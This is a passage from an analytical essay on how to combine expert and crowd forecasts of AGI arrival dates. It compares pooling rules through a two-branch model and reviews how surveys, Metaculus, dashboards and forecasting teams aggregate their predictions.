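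| Rule | Median | 90th percentile | No AGI before 2100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | start of 2035 | mid-2100 | 10.1% | 3.7% |
| Quantile averaging | spring 2042 | late 2098 | 9.9% | 8% |
| Median of medians | early 2033 | early 2071 | 5.5% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | mid-2035 | late 2083 | 7.2% | 2.6% |

The linear pool has a convenient property here. Write w̄ for the average of the forecasters' weights. Then

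F_L(t) = (1/n) × Σ[(1 − wᵢ)F_C(t) + wᵢF_N(t)]

= (1 − w̄)F_C(t) + w̄F_N(t).

When forecasters agree on both branches, the linear pool equals the forecast of one person who holds their average weight. Here that weight is 36.7%, which is below one half, so the median stays among the dates of branch C. A pool of the two optimists alone would have a median of 5.7 years, and adding the sceptic delays it by only 2.3 years. She has much more influence on the late tail, where she supplies nearly three quarters of the pool's probability after 2100.

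Quantile averaging gives 2042 because it averages waits of 5.4, 6.0 and 34.5 years, counting the sceptic's wait in full. That is an odd date for people who share these branches, because by spring 2042 AGI has a 97% chance of having arrived if current methods are enough and an 8% chance if they are not. No single value of w reproduces the combined curve, since its median matches a w of 53% but the probability it puts after 2100 matches a w of 36%.

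The median of medians is the forecast of the optimist with w at 20%. It would be the same if the sceptic's weight were 25% or 100%. But if that middle forecaster adopted the sceptic's view and raised her weight to 80%, the median of medians would jump 28 years, to mid-2061. The linear pool would move about 11 years, to late 2045, and quantile averaging would move about nine and a half. A median limits the effect of one extreme forecast, but when a group is split into two camps of similar size, one member changing sides can move it a long way.

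The geometric mean of odds almost agrees with the linear pool near its median, but they differ more in the tail. The forecasters' probabilities of no AGI before 2100 are 2.8%, 5.5% and 22%. The 22% has a lot of influence on an average, but the geometric mean works with ratios, and by that measure the 2.8% is almost as far below the combined figure of 7.2% as the 22% is above it. The geometric mean's curve doesn't correspond to a single weight either. Its median matches that of someone with w at 39%, while its probability of no AGI before 2100 matches that of someone with w at 26%.

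### Disagreement that vanishes

Quantile averaging has a serious problem when forecasters disagree widely. Suppose one person's forecast is a bell curve centred on 2032 with a standard deviation of two years, and another's is the same curve centred on 2062. Quantile averaging produces a bell curve centred on 2047 with the same standard deviation. It puts about 95% of the probability on the years 2043 to 2051, which both forecasters consider almost impossible. The linear pool keeps both peaks and has a standard deviation of about 15 years.

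*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, notes that averaging the quantiles of bell curves always gives another bell curve, which has one peak, while a linear pool of them can have several. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves that the variance of the quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the forecasts are. The variance of a linear pool is the average of the forecasts' variances plus the variance of their means, so disagreement about dates widens the combined forecast.

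Cooke also tested the rules on 49 studies in which experts had answered questions with known answers as well as the questions of interest. If an expert panel's 90% ranges are well calibrated, about 90% of the true values should fall inside them. A statistical test of calibration rejected the quantile averages at the 5% level in 28 of the studies and the linear pools in only 2. Quantile averaging gave narrower ranges, but they often missed the true values.

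Some evidence favors averaging quantiles over averaging probabilities (the linear pool). In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) show that both rules produce forecasts with the same mean, but quantile averaging always gives the lower variance. It also did better on professional forecasts of American economic growth and inflation, whether the linear pool was overconfident or underconfident. For forecasts of Covid deaths, Yu and colleagues found that each rule could do better in a different part of the distribution, for example one in the tails and the other in the middle.

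These results are probably compatible. Economists who forecast growth may differ by a percentage point or two, and the average of their forecasts is a sensible number. Cooke himself recommends quantile averaging for interpolation, such as estimating the spread of a pollutant 15 kilometres downwind from experts' estimates for 10 and 20 kilometres. Two forecasters who both assume that current methods are enough, but expect different growth in computing power, are in a similar position, but if they disagree about whether AGI needs a new paradigm, there is no halfway case in which 2047 becomes likely.

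The proof that both rules have the same mean also requires a finite mean. If a forecast puts any probability on "never", the mean is infinite, and the quantile average may not be narrower than the linear pool in the tail. In the three-forecaster example, the quantile average's 90th percentile is almost as late as the linear pool's, because the sceptic's 90th percentile is 153 years away and adds 51 years to the average.

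### Should one average probabilities or odds?

The linear pool also has a known defect. Ranjan and Gneiting prove in *Combining probability forecasts* that if two or more well-calibrated forecasters give different probabilities, any weighted average of those probabilities is miscalibrated and not sharp enough. (A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the things she calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time.) Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) extend this result to whole distributions in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, and find that linear pooling tends to make forecasts more spread out.

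Averaging opinions doesn't combine the information behind them. Suppose a dealer gives Alice, Bob and Carol one card each from a jack, a queen and a king, and the king wins. Alice sees a jack and says that Carol has a 50% chance of winning. Bob sees a queen and says the same. The average, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 50%, but anyone who knows how the game works can infer from the two answers that Carol has the king. Gneiting and Ranjan point out that pooling the information itself would be best in theory but is rarely possible.

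Statisticians can correct the linear pool if they have a record of past forecasts and outcomes. Ranjan and Gneiting pass the average through an adjustable curve, the cumulative function of a beta distribution, which can push probabilities towards 0 and 1. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues, 2025) applies this and other methods to forecasts of the first hard freeze of autumn in Norway and nearby regions, and estimates the settings from such a record. A first freeze comes almost every year at each of the paper's 103 locations. AGI will arrive for the first time once at most, so nobody can fit such a correction to AGI forecasts, and there is little reason to expect one borrowed from questions about next year's elections to work.

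Supporters of the geometric mean of odds argue that it makes better use of extreme opinions. Suppose an outsider gives some event a 10% chance, and an insider with private information gives it 1 in 1,000. The average is 5.05%. If the insider's figure were 1 in 10,000, the average would be 5.005%, so her much stronger evidence would make almost no difference. The geometric mean of odds gives 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second. This method has also tended to score slightly better than the average on resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. That may be partly because forecasters there used to be underconfident, which favours any rule that gives more extreme answers.

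The insider argument is weak for the late tail of an AGI forecast, because nobody has private information about the twenty-second century. The 4-in-a-million chance of no AGI before 2100 comes from the thin tail of branch C's lognormal curve.

When forecasters agree on how strongly new evidence favours one branch over the other, it would be convenient if the group got the same answer whether they updated before or after pooling their forecasts. Genest shows in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain conditions, only a logarithmic pool has this property. It multiplies the forecasters' probability densities, each raised to a power, and rescales the result. For a yes-or-no question with equal powers, it is the geometric mean of odds.

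If the three forecasters see evidence that had a 60% chance of appearing in branch C and a 20% chance in branch N, their weights on branch N fall from 10%, 20% and 80% to 3.6%, 7.7% and 57%. These updated weights average 22.8%. But averaging the original weights first gives 36.7%, which falls to 16.2% after updating. With the geometric mean of odds, the pooled weight falls from 32.5% to 13.8%, whether the forecasters update before or after pooling.

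Defenders of averaging reply that the mismatch arises because the optimists predicted this evidence better and so now deserve more influence. The two optimists gave it chances of 56% and 52%, and the sceptic gave it 28%. If the group multiplies each person's influence by the probability she gave to what happened, averaging after the update gives 16.2%, the same as averaging before it.

The passage of time works in the same way. The sceptic gives an 81% chance that AGI will not have arrived by January 2037, and the optimists give 21% and 29%. If it has not arrived by then, her influence should rise from a third to 62%. Cunen and colleagues use a similar rule, *hazard blending*, which averages two sources' daily chances of frost and gives more influence to the source with more simulated autumns still free of frost. Averaging the three forecasters' hazard rates each year, with equal influence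 throughout, would give only a 6.9% chance of no AGI before 2100.

The order-of-operations argument also applies much better to w than to dates. The forecasters agree on how likely the evidence is in each branch, but not on how likely it is if AGI arrives by 2037, because that depends on how much of their probability of AGI by 2037 comes from each branch. The argument therefore supports taking the geometric mean of the odds on w rather than on each date. In the example, this gives a median of spring 2034 and an 8.9% probability that AGI has not arrived by 2100, compared with mid-2035 and 7.2% when pooling date by date.

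The geometric mean of odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100% when a group divides the future into periods. Applied separately to arrival before 2037, arrival between 2037 and 2100, and no arrival before 2100, it gives 56%, 32% and 7%, which add up to 95%. Linear pools of the three probabilities always add up to 100%.

Averaging probabilities is clearly right when the estimates rest on assumptions that exclude each other and exactly one of them is true. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who put the chance of an event at 10% and 1%, and a reader who doesn't know which one to trust. If one of them is exactly right, and each is equally likely to be that one, the answer is 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds would give 3.2%. A forecaster combining her own branches C and N must use the mixture formula for the same reason. Choosing a rule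 requires judgement only when combining different people's forecasts, since an expert's overall forecast usually draws on information that the others lack.

The linear pool seems the best default for combining forecasts of dates. It preserves disagreement between the branches, and the probabilities it gives for separate periods add up correctly. Its main defect is that it makes the forecast somewhat too wide, but with AGI that is less dangerous than a forecast that is too narrow.

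### "Never" and "certainly"

The rules treat probability on "never" differently. In the example, the forecasters put 1%, 2% and 8% on it. The linear pool averages these to 3.7%, but quantile averaging gives the largest, 8%, because the sceptic's date is infinite above the 92nd percentile, which makes the average date infinite too.

Now suppose the sceptic thinks that if AGI needs a new insight, there is a 70% chance the insight never comes. She then gives a 56% chance that AGI never arrives, so she has no median date and the average of the group's medians doesn't exist. The linear pool's median moves by about two weeks. The median of medians doesn't move, provided the group counts her as later than everyone else instead of leaving her out.

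Replacing "never" with a distant year is as arbitrary here as it was for the mean wait. The average is 2188 if the sceptic's median is set to 2500, and 2355 if it is set to 3000.

The geometric mean of odds fails at the opposite extreme. If one forecaster gives a probability of exactly zero, the group's probability is also zero, however many others disagree. If another gives 100% as well, the result is undefined. A probability close to zero can also distort the result. If a forecaster who has w at zero and uses the running example's branch C replaces the optimist who has w at 10%, the new forecaster's chance of no AGI before 2100 is 4 in a million. The replacement lowers the group's chance from 7.2% to 0.4% under the geometric mean of odds, and from 10.1% to 9.2% under the linear pool.

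Organisers can limit the problem by refusing probabilities below, say, 1%. With that floor, the group's figure would be 5.2%. But the result then depends heavily on the floor they choose, and forecasters who have good reason to be confident lose the advantage that made the rule attractive.

### Averaging in a model that assumes the answer

A worse mistake, which can happen before anyone chooses a rule, is to treat conditional and overall forecasts as estimates of the same distribution. Many models of AI progress extend a trend and assume that nothing new will be necessary, so they estimate F_C, the distribution *if* current methods are enough. An expert's overall forecast already allows for the chance that they aren't, so it estimates a different distribution, even if both appear on a chart labelled "when will AGI arrive?"

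Suppose an analyst has three trend models, all of which give the running example's branch C, and one expert forecast with w at 40%. She averages the four curves:

[3F_C(t) + 0.6F_C(t) + 0.4F_N(t)]/4 = 0.9F_C(t) + 0.1F_N(t).

The combined forecast gives a 10% probability that AGI needs a new paradigm. That is a quarter of the expert's 40%, and hers was the only one of the four forecasts to address the question. Averaging moves the median arrival date from late 2035 to mid-2032, the 90th percentile from 2105 to 2045, and the probability of no AGI before 2100 from 11% to 2.8%. With nine trend models instead of three, the combined probability of needing a new paradigm would be 4%. The analyst may feel more confident with each model she adds, although none of them contains evidence against the expert's estimate.

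The other rules don't fix the error. Taking the median of the four curves gives the branch C curve and drops branch N, and giving the expert more influence only reduces the error. The models should instead inform the dates in branch C, and the weight should come from people who have considered it. Here the three models match the expert's forecast for branch C, so the correct combined forecast is hers, with w still at 40%.

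Any unstated condition can cause the same problem. LEAP's median of 2050 is conditional on its panel recognising AGI before 2100, and the AI Futures Project's recent dates are conditional on no government banning AGI. Averaging such dates with an unconditional forecast gives too little probability to the possibilities they exclude, and the result has no clear meaning under any assumption.

### Asking for the weight separately

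A way to avoid this is to ask each forecaster three questions. How likely is it that AGI needs a new insight? When will it arrive if it doesn't? When will it arrive, if ever, if it does? The organiser combines the answers to each question and only then mixes the branches:

F_R(t) = (1 − w̄)F̄_C(t) + w̄F̄_N(t),

where F̄_C and F̄_N are the linear pools of the forecasters' branches. A trend model can contribute to F̄_C without any effect on w̄. People who know a lot about computing trends but have no view on missing ideas can do the same.

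The procedure also shows what the forecasters disagree about, and lets the organiser use a different rule at each step. She could use the geometric mean of odds for w, which is the probability of a yes-or-no event, and quantile averaging for branch C if the forecasters differ only over growth rates. The result is still a proper two-branch forecast.

It can go badly wrong, however, if forecasters don't draw the line between the branches in the same place. In the earlier example, counting continual learning as new raised w from 30% to 70% and the chance of AGI by January 2037 within branch N from 2% to 51%, while the overall chance stayed at 62%. Suppose two people share those beliefs but draw the line in these two different places. Their average weight is 50%, their average chance in branch N is 27%, and both give 88% in branch C, so the procedure gives

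0.5 × 88% + 0.5 × 27% = 57%.

The two people agree completely, yet the procedure produced a number that neither believes. A linear pool of their overall forecasts would have given 62%. The organiser therefore has to define the line before asking, preferably with examples of what falls on each side.

Even with a shared definition, people's weights and dates tend to go together. Someone who thinks deep ideas are rare will probably have a high w and expect a long wait in branch N, and may expect slow progress in branch C as well. Combining each part separately breaks these links. The relation to the linear pool of the overall forecasts is

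F_L(t) = F_R(t) − Cov[w, F_C(t)] + Cov[w, F_N(t)],

where the covariances are taken across forecasters. Each is negative if people with higher weights give AGI a lower chance of arriving by date t in that branch.

To see the size of the effect, we can give the three forecasters different dates but keep the spreads and the 10% chance of "never" from the running example. The medians for branch N are conditional on the idea eventually coming.

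| Forecaster or rule | Median in C | Median in N | AGI by January 2037 | No AGI before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 10% | 3 years | 20 years | 89% | 1.3% |
| w = 20% | 5 years | 40 years | 71% | 5.5% |
| w = 80% | 10 years | 80 years | 10% | 48% |
| Linear pool of overall forecasts | | | 57% | 18% |
| Each part combined separately | | | 52% | 12% |

Separate combination lowers the chance of both an early arrival and a very late one, because it pairs the sceptic's high weight with the optimists' shorter waits for an insight, and the optimists' low weights with the sceptic's slow version of branch C.

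Whether that is an error depends on why the answers go together. If the sceptic's long wait and high weight both follow from one theory of intelligence, that theory is right or wrong as a whole, and the linear pool of overall forecasts treats it that way. It gives each person influence over branch N in proportion to her own w, so the sceptic has 73% of the influence over the estimate of how long a new insight would take. But if the optimists are just as good at judging that question, there is no reason to discount their answers just because they think a new insight probably won't be needed.

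An organiser who has asked all three questions can calculate both versions, since the answers also determine each person's overall forecast. The organiser can also ask for the overall forecast directly. If someone says the chance of AGI by 2037 is 40%, but their answers to the three questions imply 62%, they have probably misunderstood the line between the branches or not thought about one of them. It is better to find that out before including their numbers in an average.

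## How do existing surveys, platforms and models combine the views?

The best-known combined forecasts of AGI come from asking people when it will arrive, or how likely it is to arrive by a given date. None of them includes a question about w, so a reader has to work out how much doubt about current methods is in the published number by working backwards from the rule that produced it.

### 1,714 smoothed curves

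Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 answered a question about when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three date-probability pairs. The team fitted a gamma curve to each person's pairs and averaged the curves, so the result is a linear pool. The pooled probability reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

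A linear pool preserves disagreement between people, but the gamma fit can remove some of the uncertainty in one person's forecast. A gamma curve always rises to 100%, so it can't represent a chance that AGI never arrives. Its density also has at most one peak, so it can't represent a forecast in which AGI is most likely to arrive in one of two separate periods.

Suppose a respondent holds the running example with w at 50%. She would put the chance of AGI arriving within 10, 20 and 50 years at 45%, 57% and 78%. A gamma distribution fitted to these answers by least squares comes within about one percentage point of all three. But it gives a 22% chance of arrival in the first two years, compared with 3% in her own forecast, and a 2% chance that AGI still hasn't arrived after 200 years, compared with her 5.5%.

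If the survey instead asks her for the dates at which she reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, she answers 3, 13 and 94 years. The gamma curve that best fits those dates leaves only about a 1% chance of no AGI before 2100, whereas her own figure and the first fit's are both 14%. Both fits put the median within a year of hers. The survey's 50% date of 2047 may therefore summarize the middle of people's forecasts fairly, but its 10% by 2027 and its late tail could depend a good deal on the choice of curve.

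The survey put each kind of question to a random half of the respondents. The median was 34 years for people given fixed years and 17 years for people given fixed probabilities. The published figure of 24 years combines the two groups. Curve fitting hardly moves the median in the example above, so the gap probably comes from how people answer rather than from the fitting. Raising w from 30% to 60% in the running example moves the median by a similar amount, about 15 years.

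The survey's much later date for the full automation of labour, 2116, comes from a separate group of 774 respondents, who answered a question about *occupations*. Sarma and colleagues attribute the delay to deployment, but the question told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and Grace and colleagues don't know why the two dates are 69 years apart. They suspect some of the gap is a framing effect.

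The narrow band around the pooled forecast in the chart shows how precisely the survey measured the average view. It is thinner than in the 2022 survey because more people responded, but individual forecasts remained scattered, as the sample of them in the chart suggests. The chart doesn't separate forecasters who give late dates because they think an idea is missing from those who expect slow progress with current methods.

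The data are now three years old, but as of early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated this as the most recent large survey of experts.

### Whoever visited last

On the prediction platform Metaculus, about 1,900 people have forecast when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast was November 2030, with quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036.

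Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) covers dates up to December 2199, and forecasters can put probability beyond that range. This probability includes both "never" and any date from 2200 on, and in February 2025 it was 1.7% of the combined forecast. If needing a new insight meant that AGI would never come, the average w could be at most 1.7%. The limit rises to 15% with the running example's branch N, which leaves about 12% after 2199, and to 35% with Lindy's law counted from the transformer.

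The quartiles are even less informative. The median is about 2.5 times as far from the forecast date as the lower quartile is, and the upper quartile is about 2.5 times as far as the median. A single lognormal curve would produce the same pattern. But if w is less than 25% and branch N is slow, nearly all of that branch lies beyond the upper quartile, so these three dates cannot show it.

Metaculus describes its combined forecast as a consensus of recent predictions. It keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers them from oldest to newest, and gives number n a weight proportional to e^(√n). For a yes-or-no question, it takes the weighted median. For a date question, it takes a weighted average of the forecasters' probability distributions, known as a linear pool. If all 1,900 forecasts were active, the latest 200 would have about 91% of the total weight.

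This rule responds quickly to news, but it also responds to who feels like updating. Suppose 30% of the 1,900 are sceptics with w at 80%, and the rest have w at 10%, so that the average is 31%. An impressive new model comes out and 200 people revise their dates, only 20 of them sceptics. The sceptics' share of the influence drops from 30% to 12%, and the average w drops to 18%, although nobody has changed her mind about whether AGI needs a new idea. A sceptic can prevent this by reaffirming her old forecast, which makes it count as recent. Someone who expects nothing to happen for decades has little reason to keep coming back. (Metaculus also withdraws old forecasts automatically, but by default only after 10% of a question's lifetime, which here is about 18 years.)

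The weighted median has a different effect on the yes-or-no question of whether the first AGI will be based on deep learning. It put the probability that it won't be at 5%, while the average of the individual forecasts would have been 15%.

Metaculus comes close to collecting w, though not by design. Its interface lets a forecaster build a date forecast from up to five curves and set the weight of each with a slider, so someone who thinks in two branches can enter a curve for each. The published curve merges the components from all forecasters and doesn't show the weights they set.

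The platform used to publish a second forecast that also weighted people by skill. For questions that resolved in 2021, its average squared error (Brier score) was 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the ordinary community forecast. The gain on these short-term questions was so small that weighting by past accuracy seems unlikely to settle a disagreement about new paradigms.

In February 2025 the median was April 2030. A year later it was April 2033, according to a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved, and by the second half of 2026 it was back in 2030. In the current curve, a quarter of the probability lies in the six years after the median, or about 4 percentage points a year, so a three-year swing needs a change of only about 12 points in the probability of arrival by a given date. Because of the recency rule, some of that change could come from a change in who was forecasting.

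### A dashboard of different questions

Goodheart Labs runs a dashboard that merges forecasts from the forecasting sites Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi. On 23 May 2026, its combined forecast for AGI was 2031, with an 80% range of 2027 to 2043, according to *Timeline* (2026), a compilation of predictions. *Timeline* warns that the dashboard combines differently worded questions, including markets on whether AI will pass a Turing test.

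An easier milestone is less likely to need a new idea, so its w is lower. Suppose a dashboard gives equal weight to three curves, one for AGI with w at 30% and two for a Turing test that current methods are sure to pass. The merged forecast then puts 10% on a slow branch, though no forecaster gave that figure for either milestone. Averaging conditional and overall forecasts, as discussed earlier, creates a similar problem.

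The range limits how much weight the running example's branch N can have, because at most 10% of the merged forecast's probability can lie after 2043. Branch N still has a 90% chance of no AGI by then, so its weight can be at most about 11%. Counting Lindy's law from the transformer raises that limit to nearly 30%.

*Timeline* also reports that Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, gives a 30% chance that AGI can be built under the present paradigm, an opinion that no date on the dashboard could express. Taken literally, his estimate means a w of 70%, which puts the median in the running example in late 2055.

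### Arguments that the medians left out

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 forecasters spent four months predicting catastrophic risks and the arrival of advanced AI. Hadshar, writing with the institute, summarises their forecasts and the reasons teams gave for them.

The teams repeatedly discussed whether current methods would be enough to reach AGI. One cited the scaling hypothesis, according to which AGI needs no further theoretical breakthrough, as a reason for short timelines. Another recorded the view that AI research at the time was a dead end and that something better than deep learning would be necessary. A third said its members disagreed mainly because some extrapolated from recent models while others considered 75 years of failed optimism.

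The published results are medians for whole groups. For a system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three other tests, the superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120, and the experts' median was 2046. A median of 2060 could result if everybody expected slow progress, or if the group had two camps and the middle forecaster fell between them. The team rationales show that forecasters disagreed about new insights, but not how many people were on each side or how sure they were.

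Forecasts also depend on who answers. About 30 superforecasters answered the tournament question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and they gave a median probability of 21% by 2050. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median of 13% for AGI by 2070. The survey's definition was stricter, requiring AI that could cheaply replace human labour or change the economy as profoundly, but the forecasters who chose to answer the AI questions may also have differed from those who didn't.

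Hadshar also describes an attempt to put the superforecasters' answers into the model behind Cotra's forecast. That model estimates when developers could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. The answers lowered the probability for 2050 from about 46% to about 20%. However, the analysis kept Cotra's estimates of how much computing power would be necessary, so the result could reflect the superforecasters' views on prices and spending but not any doubt about whether computing power would be enough. Their direct forecast for Bostrom's affirmation in 2050 was also about 20%, but this match is not evidence that they accepted the model.

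Cotra expected her model to be too optimistic about the next few years, when data or testing might hold developers back, and too pessimistic about dates like 2075, because by then somebody would probably have found a completely different route. So she saw something like branch N as a reason to raise the probabilities for later dates.

Epoch AI's 2023 review of timeline models covered both models of this kind and models that make no assumption about computing power. Among models built on the details of AI development, Epoch's staff found Cotra's the most compelling, with a median of 2052. Among models built on historical base rates, they preferred Davidson's, with a median after 2100. Weighting these two models partly substitutes for choosing w, because only Cotra's assumes that enough computing power will suffice. But it is a poor substitute, because Davidson's overall forecast doesn't assume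 that current methods will fail.

The review also shows what a change of rule can do to a real group. The forecasting team Samotsvety gave its combined probabilities of AGI in January 2023, for a system that could pass a demanding Turing test. Epoch's version fitted a gamma curve to each member's forecast and took the geometric mean of odds:

| AGI by | Samotsvety's own figure | Gamma curves and geometric mean of odds |
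|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 31% | 28% |
| 2050 | 63% | 59% |
| 2100 | 81% | 89% |

The probability of no AGI by 2100 falls from 19% to 11%. Both changes could have contributed, because gamma curves assign no probability to AGI never arriving, and the geometric mean gives confident forecasts of an early arrival a lot of influence over the late tail.

### Three methods, one engine

The AI Futures Project combines methods as well as people's views. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each author mixes three methods. Coding uplift has the most weight because the authors find it easier to say how much uplift an automated coder would provide than what task length or revenue it would correspond to.

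Each method estimates how capable an AI must be to count as an automated coder, measured in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with better algorithms. All of them then use the same model of computing power, researchers and automation to determine when AI will reach that level. For the revenue method, the authors assume that revenue grows exponentially with capability, at the past rate of tenfold for every 15 points on a capabilities index, and guess the leading company's annual revenue when the coder arrives. The task-length method does the same with the length of tasks, and the uplift method uses the current level of uplift and how fast it is growing.

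When the three methods give similar dates, they agree only about how high the threshold for AGI is, because all three assume that progress towards it will continue. Their mixture estimates F_C whatever weights an author chooses, so the author can account for branch N only by adjusting the result by hand afterwards.

By Bayes' rule, the agreement should change w only slightly. Suppose the methods had a 70% chance of agreeing in branch C and a 60% chance in branch N. Their agreement would then lower w from 20% to 18%. Mistakenly treating the methods as three independent observations, each three times as likely in branch C as in branch N, would lower it to less than 1%.

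Kokotajlo was struck that the methods agreed, because he had guessed their parameters without first working out the dates they implied. This is reasonable evidence that he did not tune them to match, though the group admits its members may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of a simple version before he set his uplift parameters. Even if all the guesses were unbiased, the methods would still share the same assumption.

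A method that could have failed in branch N would be better evidence. Halstead noted in August that the group was not yet tracking research taste, the judgement to choose promising experiments. He cited early results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, though only on tasks with checkable answers. If new ideas are what current methods lack, the problem is more likely to show in a trend in research taste than in a trend in revenue.

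The group preserves some of its members' disagreement by not averaging their forecasts into one. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 35% to 65% for the probability of expert-level AI before 2028. This range shows how far apart the members are, but not whether they disagree about the speed of progress or the need for a new paradigm.

### Five people and a middle one

Sentinel, a small forecasting team, asked its members in 2026 when an AI system would be much better than the best human at every cognitive task. This is superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI as RAND defines it. The forecasts assumed no catastrophe and no slowdown imposed by governments or AI developers.

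The five forecasters' medians were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. Sentinel published the median of these, 2031, after correcting a misprint of 2039. If the forecaster at 2031 moved to 2045, the published date would become 2038.

Averaging the five forecasters' dates gives 2036. A linear pool averages their full probability distributions, which Sentinel didn't publish. If each distribution were lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1, the pool's median would be about 2033 and its 90th percentile about 2064. The middle forecaster's 90th percentile would be about 2044, so the choice of method for combining the forecasts would move the 90th percentile by 20 years but the median by only two or three.

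The latest 90th percentile in the group is more informative about w than the headline figure. It was "never", so at least one forecaster gave a 10% chance or more that superintelligence would never arrive, which the median of medians does not show. The question had already excluded wars, bans and voluntary pauses, so the remaining reasons are mostly that superintelligence is impossible in practice or that nobody finds a necessary idea. Assuming that current methods, if sufficient, would always produce superintelligence eventually, this forecaster's wn must be at least 10%, and so must her w. If she thinks a missing idea has an even chance of being found eventually, her w is at least 20%.

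The table compares the main aggregates, including the LEAP panel discussed earlier. The medians differ partly because they are for different milestones and partly because the forecasters disagree.

| Aggregate | Rule | "Never" and the far tail | Latest median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Gamma curve for each person, then a linear pool | No room for "never" | 2047 for all tasks, 2116 for all jobs (2023 data) |
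| Metaculus | Linear pool dominated by recent forecasts | One box for "never" and all dates after 2199 | November 2030 |
| Goodheart Labs dashboard | Merges differently worded questions from three sites | At most 10% after 2043 | 2031 |
| LEAP | Medians of separate answers | Part of the 20% with no agreement before 2100 | 2050, if the panel agrees before 2100 |
| 2022 tournament | Median of each group's answers | 95th percentile of 2120 for superforecasters | 2060 for superforecasters, 2046 for experts |
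| AI Futures Project | Each author's mixture of three methods, adjusted by hand | Excludes bans and pauses | 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher |
| Sentinel | Median of medians | Excludes catastrophes and slowdowns; "never" counts as a very late date | 2031 for superintelligence |
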